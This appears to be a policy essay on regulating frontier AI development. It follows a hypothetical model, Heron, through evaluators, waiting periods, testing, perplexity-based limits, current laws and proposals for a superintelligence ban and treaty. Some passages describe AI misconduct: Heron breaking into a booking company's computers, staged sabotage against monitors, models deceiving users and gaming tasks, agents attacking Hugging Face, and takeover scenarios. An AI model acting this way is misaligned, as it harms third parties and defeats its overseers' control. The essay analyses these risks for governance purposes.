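Heron's developer chose the tests, ran them and wrote the safety case, so someone independent needs to check its work. Evaluators embedded in the company can do this. In September, Amodei proposed giving them nearly the same access as a company's internal risk team and the right to publish their findings with limited redactions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

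Inside access matters because the danger depends on more than the model. Albert Ziegler leads AI work at XBOW, a cybersecurity company that tests unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. He told CNBC that outside testing can show whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, an evaluator may also need to see its instructions, tools, permissions and safety controls, and the logs of what it tried to do. An outsider questioning Heron could discover that it can write software for breaking into a bank, but would have to read the company's network rules to learn whether Heron could send that software anywhere. Ziegler adds that evaluators may still miss a serious risk if it appears only under a combination of conditions they did not try.

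Ziegler's team has no veto. It can record a risk the developer missed and make sure the developer knows about it before release, but the company decides what to do. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, contrasts this with the powers of American bank examiners. They can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. She says that if an AI company picks its own evaluators, controls what they see and is free to ignore them, the arrangement looks a lot like an internal compliance department.

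Hill's criticism applies to evaluators who rely on a company's promise. Under the law Amodei proposed in November, the evaluators still couldn't stop Heron, but regulators who learned of their findings could. Hill also warns against expecting too much from the banking model. Examiners have failed to prevent major bank collapses, and critics often say afterwards that they were too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large firms over small competitors.

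METR, the non-profit that estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, agreed in October to assess the company's models and safety practices. Anthropic also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and with CAISI, a US government body that Amodei thinks could set capability thresholds. When METR published its findings in November, Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence for commercial reasons, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Diario TI. METR could therefore know more than it could publish, and readers had to rely on its judgement.

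Readers can do that only if they trust the evaluators' independence. Critics accuse Anthropic of recommending evaluators with conflicts of interest, and a polemical Hot Air column claims that the company, its investors and its founders directly control the evaluating institutions. That claim is greatly exaggerated, since CAISI and the British institute belong to governments. The worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to embarrass it. A law could reduce the problem by letting the regulator appoint and pay the evaluators.

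### The wait before Heron helps build its successor

Staff may now use Heron for ordinary work, but using it to develop more capable models is a separate step, subject to a waiting period. The wait would be 60 to 90 days under Amodei's proposed law. In Anthropic's own trial, it is 14 days from the end of training, for models that advance the frontier. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time, and argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. It also gives human researchers time to study the model first.

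How much a wait slows a company down depends on how useful the new model is. Work on the successor continues during the wait, but with the older model. If the older model would need 180 days to help build the successor and Heron would need 60, the two kinds of wait have quite different effects:

| Wait | Time to build the successor |
|---|---|
| None | 60 days |
| 14 days | About 69 days |
| 60 days | 100 days |
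| 90 days | 120 days |

In general, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast, waiting *w* days to use it delays the successor by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, provided the work isn't finished before the wait ends. The delay is tiny if the model barely speeds up research, and approaches the full length of the wait as the speedup grows.

Waits would matter most if AI systems became able to build their successors in a few days, because each new model would have to wait the full period before it could contribute. A 14-day wait would allow a chain of at most about 26 models a year, each building the next, while a 90-day wait would allow about four. However, the rule limits only the number of models in the chain, and each could still be a large improvement on the last. The older model could also keep improving its successor during the wait, if it were good enough to do so without human help.

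Both Amodei's proposed law and Anthropic's rule exempt safety work. Anthropic will use a new model for security and alignment research during the 14 days, once it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. Without the exemption, safety researchers would lose access to their best tool during a wait meant to let their research catch up.

The exemption is hard to apply because safety work and capability work overlap. For example, engineers might use Heron to find training tasks that reward cheating. Removing those tasks would make the successor more honest, and probably a better programmer too. If the company could call such work safety research, it could continue much of its normal development during the wait. Embedded evaluators could check logs of staff requests to Heron, but someone would still have to decide in advance which projects are exempt.

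Safety work is also risky to give to a model that people barely understand. If Heron turned out to be misaligned, the company would not want it to have helped write its own monitoring software. The exemption is therefore safest for tasks whose results people can easily check, such as finding a flaw in a computer system that engineers can then confirm.

### Testing, release and withdrawal

Before customers can use Heron, independent testers examine it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for compulsory testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He named four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers would add skilled staff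 quickly, but if companies could choose among them, a lenient tester might attract the most business.

The government could then block the release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. For example, an official could block Heron for helping people make a virus more infectious, but not for giving answers about an election that the president disliked. Amodei's November plan also covers training and internal use, so a regulator could have intervened months earlier, when only staff were using Heron.

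A company can also release a model in stages. Heron might go first to a few security firms, then to paying businesses, and only later to the public. At each stage, the developer watches for misuse and for behaviour the tests missed, while the number of people who could cause harm is still small. Anthropic has used a similar approach both internally and externally. The Straits Times reports that it delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in late November the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

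Some problems will appear only after release. For example, a customer might ask Heron to find cheap hotel rooms, and it might break into a booking company's computers to get better prices. Heron's developer would have to report this promptly under Amodei's June plan, and the November version would also make serious incidents public. Prompt reports let other companies look for the same fault in their own models and let the regulator see whether the safety case was wrong. If one of its assumptions has failed, the approval based on it should no longer apply.

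Amodei compares the final step to grounding an unsafe aircraft, and wants the government to be able to reverse a release. This works as long as Heron runs only on computers its developer controls, because the company can cut off customers and switch the model off. If the company had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. The decision to publish weights is therefore close to final, and the tests beforehand have to be more demanding.

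Withdrawing Heron does not compensate the booking company. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with courts dividing responsibility according to fault. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Under this approach, Heron's developer could still lose a lawsuit if it had passed every test but ignored customers who warned it about break-ins.

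Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability can't keep people safe by itself. Damages can make a company careful about harms it could afford to pay for. They do much less to deter it from taking a small risk of a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because it can't pay more than it has. A court also acts after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a permanent loss of control.

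### Blocking a model whose safeguards lag

The rules so far let Heron proceed one step at a time, but a company that passed every step could still move very quickly. Amodei's fifth principle limits the overall pace by letting regulators block a model whose abilities have advanced faster than its safeguards.

For example, suppose that once a model can finish a week-long research project by itself, its developer must have monitors that stop 90 per cent of the sabotage attempts testers stage. Once the model can finish a month-long project, the monitors must stop 99 per cent. Heron meets the lower standard. During training, its successor becomes able to do month-long projects while the company's monitors still stop only 95 per cent, so the regulator halts the work until they reach 99 per cent. The company would not have had to stop if its monitors had already met that standard, so the rule delays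 a developer only for as long as its safety measures fall short.

Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A cap is easier to check, because regulators can estimate before a training run starts how many operations it will need. But it would stop a company with excellent safeguards and miss one that had found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing. Computing power is still useful as a first filter, as in his June proposal, where it determined which models needed testing.

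The rule's weak point is how it measures safety. Researchers have many tests of what models can do, but testing a monitor against staged sabotage shows only how well it catches the kinds of sabotage that testers thought of. Amodei has not said which safeguards should match which abilities. Until someone specifies these details, nobody can tell whether the rule would have halted Heron's successor for a week or several years.

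### OpenAI's proposed limits

The flexible limits that Altman and Brockman suggested are one of two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under the other, which resembles Amodei's thresholds, developers should demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before they go beyond each successive level of capability. The flexible limits would restrict how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers learned to align it perfectly. Altman and Brockman argue that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable.

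If Heron's successor passed every safety test, Amodei's rule would let the company continue, but OpenAI's limit might still hold the model back because it had become too intelligent for people to follow what it was doing. Altman expects the difficulty of monitoring and aligning models to be the constraint on progress in the near term. After that, he wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

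OpenAI would make passing the first threshold depend on *monitorability*, or how well people can see what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Altman and Brockman say models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki suggests that developing something better than chain-of-thought monitors might be a suitable milestone.

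Altman and Brockman want shared standards partly because a company that is cautious on its own loses ground. They say that in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and that this set it back against its competitors. It could not tell whether other laboratories were being as careful. Yet their plan relies on standards agreed among companies and gives government no specific role, as Diario TI observes. The companies would have to stop themselves, whereas a regulator could stop Heron's successor under Amodei's plan.

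### Perplexity as a yardstick

Shared limits need a measure that works for every company's models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI proposes *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, before each *token* (a word or part of a word), gives a probability to every token that might come next. The better it predicts, the more probability it gives to the tokens that follow.

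A passage of two tokens is enough to show the calculation. Suppose a model gave the first token that actually appeared a probability of 1/2, and the second a probability of 1/8. Multiplying them gives 1/16. Because there are two tokens, we take the square root, which gives an average probability of 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this average, so it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. For a passage of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

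perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.39 in the example and 0 for a perfect predictor. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the main published scores and the perplexity calculated from each logarithm.

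| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

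Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He proposes that developers commit to a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He thinks this is urgent because AI could help produce a wave of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and he doubts safety research would speed up enough to keep up.

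Perplexity has a practical advantage over most tests of ability because developers can measure it during pre-training, before anyone has given the model tools or put it to work. If the industry had agreed on a limit of 0.70, the developer of Heron's successor could stop the run on reaching it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus also considers perplexity much better than computing power for setting a limit, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

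Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Laboratories test on different texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made after pre-training, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some of what people write is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, ever smaller changes in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

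The most serious blind spot is probably progress made after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses OpenAI's graph as evidence of this. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same despite being nearly three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped hardly any of that progress, so the limit would have to rely heavily on the "other measurements" Pachocki mentions.

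In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) raises a further problem with comparisons between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a page equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 120, a model that splits the page into 120 tokens would score 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 160 would score 0.75 and appear much closer to a limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

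Some outsiders are more positive. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. Mowshowitz thinks all frontier companies should publish their scores, because changes within one family of models are informative even when scores from different companies aren't comparable. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure of capability. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of ability, though Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named one.

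Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Reuters found that he had not specified the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A company could therefore support the proposal without knowing whether it would ever have to stop.

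### What is binding in December 2026

No country requires everything that Heron's developer has had to do. Among the laws in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest. Companies offering the largest general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company if it refuses. But this power applies to models on the European market, so the Commission could not use it to stop Heron's training in California.

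The main American laws come from the states. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, which makes developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. California also requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company still chooses what its framework contains, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developer registration starting in November 2026, WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

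Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let Congress override state rules for frontier AI only on the specific points that a federal law already covers.

At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets out voluntary commitments for companies on internal controls and outside auditing. CNA (2026) reports that officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. The companies will hire the external auditors themselves, so Hill's doubts about evaluators chosen by the company also apply here. Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think voluntary commitments are enough, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

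| Rule or commitment | Main duties of frontier developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
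| New York, RAISE Act | Disclose safety procedures, report incidents | Registration from November 2026, law in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclose safety procedures, report incidents | Passed in early 2026 |
| Companies' own frameworks | Apply the thresholds and safeguards each company has chosen | Voluntary in content, though California makes large developers follow what they publish |
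| White House accord | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum control standards, and aim for a board committee to review compliance, by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary |

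## The case for restraint

Supporters of restraint doubt that tests, evaluators and waiting periods can make superintelligence safe. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong aims could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Nobody can yet show that such a system would have the right aims, or tell before training a model how dangerous it will be. They conclude that governments must set a limit well short of superintelligence and keep it until somebody knows how to go further safely.

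Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for restraint in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that building superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, gives a shorter account of the danger and a draft treaty to prevent it.

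### Why a failure could be final

The argument starts with how developers make these systems. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. An AI company instead runs a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of weights until the model scores well. Its engineers can't read the model's aims from those weights or set a particular aim by editing them. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks, so a wrong aim matters more with each generation.

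Scher and colleagues describe two ways advanced AI could cause human extinction. An AI might kill people deliberately, perhaps to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not require them to survive. For example, a system trying to run as many calculations as possible could cover the world's farmland with power stations. The MIRI researchers think humanity could probably survive the other dangers of AI, such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and police states. They add that a halt would reduce those dangers too, so even people who are not worried about misalignment can support one.

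One reply is that the evidence for near-certain doom is thin. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the argument depends on several uncertain claims all being true. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to each of three claims: that the first superintelligence would have dangerous aims, that it would then escape control, and that losing control would kill everyone. Their estimate of the risk of extinction should be about 51 per cent, which is terrible but far below the near-certainty that the book's title implies.

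Most AI researchers give far lower figures. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, and the rest put the chance lower. Because these are opinions about something that has never happened, they don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but they don't support near-certainty either.

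Scher and colleagues answer that the case for a halt does not require near-certainty of extinction, because even a 10 per cent chance is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a 10 per cent risk, but it makes a halt harder to defend against the alternative of developing AI with precautions. Hardly any safeguard could lower a 99 per cent risk enough, whereas good safeguards might lower a 10 per cent risk a great deal. If the risk is 10 per cent, the case for stopping therefore depends on whether anyone can show that safeguards would lower it that much.

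### Why the limit must come early

Scher and colleagues at MIRI say they cannot fully defend their view of alignment in a paper about treaties, but they cite as evidence that developers still fail at easier problems. Users can still trick the most advanced models into giving answers that developers tried to block. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and deceive users, despite developers' best efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Nobody could then study the failure the way investigators studied plane crashes, which helped make aircraft safer.

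These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but reliable methods may still be possible, and a system can have faults without being uncontrollable. The argument for restraint, however, depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can currently demonstrate safety. Developers who accept that claim can still disagree with MIRI about who has to prove what, a question on which the Rio and Wingspread statements also differ.

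Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their abilities, but they would stop so early because nobody can confidently forecast what a model will be able to do before training it. Waiting for a dangerous model to appear would also make control much harder. If governments banned further training only after a company had trained a model that can do AI research by itself, anyone running copies of that model could still use them to invent more efficient training methods, so inspectors would have to watch what every copy was doing. If governments stop training before such a model exists, they need to control only training.

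### Häggström's objection to pacing

Häggström illustrates the same unpredictability by comparing AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver can hardly see his own hand, so slowing from 90 km/h to 50 would only delay the fall.

How well the comparison works depends on how far the driver can see. On a dry road, an alert driver needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h and 28 metres from 50 km/h. Slowing to 50 would let a driver who can see 40 metres ahead stop in time, but neither speed is safe if he can see less than one metre. Amodei's plan assumes that tests and embedded evaluators let a company see far enough to stop in time. Häggström assumes they don't, and the researchers Westover and Sheffield share his doubts about the tests, as Common Dreams reports.

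Häggström objects that Anthropic's 14-day wait would add little time. He supposes that once AI starts improving itself, Anthropic can train six more generations of Claude before it loses the power to stop them. If each generation has to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months. He considers this estimate generous because it assumes that nobody makes progress during the waits and that no overhang builds up, and because six generations may be far too many.

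By the same arithmetic, the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would gain 360 to 540 days. Häggström acknowledges this proposal but objects that Anthropic won't adopt such waits unless its competitors must do so too. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, considers the pace "too fast" even with the longer waits. He told TechCrunch that Amodei's proposals would still let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

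The calculation is a fair estimate of how little time the waits would gain, though it may be too high, since the company can keep working with its older model. But it assumes that every wait only postpones a disaster that is coming anyway. If researchers used one of the six waits to discover that the new model was deceiving them, and the company stopped, that wait would have been worth far more than 14 days. This defence of waiting works only if the company would stop, and nobody outside Anthropic can currently make it do so.

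Häggström also makes a moral argument that does not depend on the arithmetic. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He therefore wants companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this position, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it. The two sides disagree mainly about what rivals would do.

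### How long a pause should last

Alexander's earlier *Pause For Thought*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate on pausing AI, hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, among people who all thought the technology dangerous. Many of the participants had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter that March requesting a six-month pause, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend that proposal. Alexander explains that the letter was a compromise between stronger positions, and that people signed it to show support for one of those positions.

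The participants had good reasons not to defend the six-month pause. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare before training their next big models, so the pause might not have stopped anything. When it ended, companies would have had better hardware and might have advanced suddenly. The companies that cared most about safety were also the most likely to comply, so they would have fallen behind the others. Alignment researchers would have gained six months, but with only weak models to study.

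Some participants preferred to wait for a sign of danger before pausing. Companies would stop just before dangerous AI appeared, when researchers had the best models to experiment on. The pause would be slightly shorter than the leader's lead over its rivals, so a developer two years ahead could stop for almost two years and still be first, without anyone else's agreement. Alexander notes that the difficulty is knowing when the danger is near and how large the lead is.

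Scher and colleagues reject this plan because the sign might come too late. The plan also requires people to agree beforehand on what counts as a sign. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was alarming enough to count, but no company had promised a long pause after an event of that kind. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Senator Sanders's office complains that companies have said they would pause if their models became hard to operate safely, but have taken no meaningful steps to support that commitment.

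Others would pause until a regulator is ready. David Manheim proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would quickly approve small models and examine frontier ones closely. Alexander argues that regulators tend to fail by blocking too much, which is reassuring if blocking too little might lead to extinction. He credits the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with preventing any major accident since 1975, though it also prevented almost all new plants. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is an exception to that safety record. Even an overcautious agency would not protect against a model that could deceive its examiners or was dangerous during testing.

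People who expect such models want a total stop, either permanently or until someone shows that superintelligence is safe. Alexander found it hard to imagine a stop that would work for more than a few years, partly because countries that refused to join could keep developing AI.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

In the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public asked for a ban on developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues quote its two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Both must be met, so the ban would continue if scientists agreed that a method was safe but most voters still opposed superintelligence.

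Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

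Perhaps nobody will ever meet these conditions. A determined minority of scientists could prevent a consensus, and voters might refuse their consent because they fear for their jobs. The requirement for a successful record is particularly hard to satisfy if MIRI is right about the danger. Researchers could spend 20 years aligning weak models perfectly, but if the hardest problems appear only in much stronger ones, that record would be little evidence that they could align a superintelligence.

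The MIRI researchers accept that a halt might last for decades. They reason that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can end it early if the problem proves easy. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also doubt that companies could shorten the halt by having AI do the alignment research, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

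If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a ban on it should stay in place until someone can meet the conditions for lifting it, even if nobody ever does. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent and expects great benefits would think the same conditions require far too much proof. Rewording the conditions cannot satisfy both this person and someone who thinks extinction is likely, because they disagree about how large the risk is.

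### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would make the prohibition permanent. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced the plan on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

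The bill would ban acquiring, distributing, developing or deploying superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In a statement reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would also immediately halt other dangerous abilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or creating new AI in place of human researchers. As he describes it, the bill would forbid the full self-improvement that Amodei wants to prevent with waiting periods.

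Once the pause on advanced models ended, companies would need approval from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence both to develop and to deploy them. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. The bill includes prison terms for individuals and what its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Others who broke the rules could be banned from working in the industry for ten years, The Standard reports.

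The permanent ban defines superintelligence by what a system can do, for instance whether it could disempower humanity. But if nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, as advocates of restraint argue, a company might learn that it had broken the law only after building a superintelligence. During the pause, the limit of 10²⁵ operations reduces this danger because a company can calculate beforehand how many operations training will use. After the pause, the department would need its own rules to stop companies early enough. The bill would give it some room to write them by also restricting systems that could help to create superintelligence.

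Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times. These endorsements show that some people in the industry want more than pacing, but they don't show how many do.

Neither bill has left its committee. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the prospects in Congress improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. But unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January 2027. President Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, could also veto either bill,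 and Congress would then need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override him.

### The draft international agreement

An American law could not stop developers in other countries, so the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues published a detailed draft of such an agreement in November 2025. They want the United States and China to lead it, because they estimate that an American halt alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Both countries would have a seat and a veto on an executive council, and a technical body would run the system. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could admit more members.

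The draft's first limits are on the computing power used for training, chosen because inspectors can measure it. The draft describes its numbers as best guesses that negotiators should revise.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing, on site, and may monitor it |
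| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that existed before the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the computing threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the permitted amount of computation. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly to leave a margin for better methods. Any unauthorised training that breaks the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the finished model could do.

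Governments then have to find the chips. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to register every linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip made for AI, and move it to a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A group of chips below the threshold could stay hidden, but it could not break the main limit in a reasonable time.

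Cheating would require more chips, and larger numbers are harder to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s from their power use and other evidence. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that AI chips use, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines used to print them. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

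At those sites, inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the work that operators had declared. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

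Limits on computing would weaken over time if research continued. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be trained within a limit of 10²⁴ a little over two years from now. A single invention could bring much of that reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2.

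The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and training spread across many small sites. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited parts of this research. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI would be much harder to find.

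Under the draft, whistleblowers could receive asylum, and governments could demand challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, so China and the United States, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each block inspections of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by leaving both countries free to use their own satellites and spies, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious.

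If a country broke the agreement, or an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the work through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. The attacker would have to explain the attack's purpose publicly, stop once the threat had ended and not annex territory. Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack, but a country outside the agreement would not have made that promise.

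Much of today's AI would remain legal. People could still use existing models, and companies could develop AI for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars. The technical body could let such projects exceed the training limit. Factories could keep making AI chips, though the council might limit how many.

This permissiveness depended on what models could do in August 2025. Scher and colleagues judged that those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited. If METR is roughly right about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress, an agreement signed today would also have to control how people use the strongest existing models.

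### The powers that enforcement needs

Critics object that such an agreement could make governments dangerously powerful. Officials would know where the world's AI chips were and what was running on them, and could follow scientists from job to job. An authoritarian government could use the same powers to watch opponents or block research that embarrassed it.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but think the present course carries far more risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit abuse by sharing control among countries, defining the new powers narrowly and making their use transparent.

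That comparison depends on someone succeeding at alignment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, no small group would control it, and the better defence of intrusive government powers is that they might prevent extinction. The danger of a few people seizing power matters more to those who think alignment might work, and they have to weigh it against the powers they would give governments.

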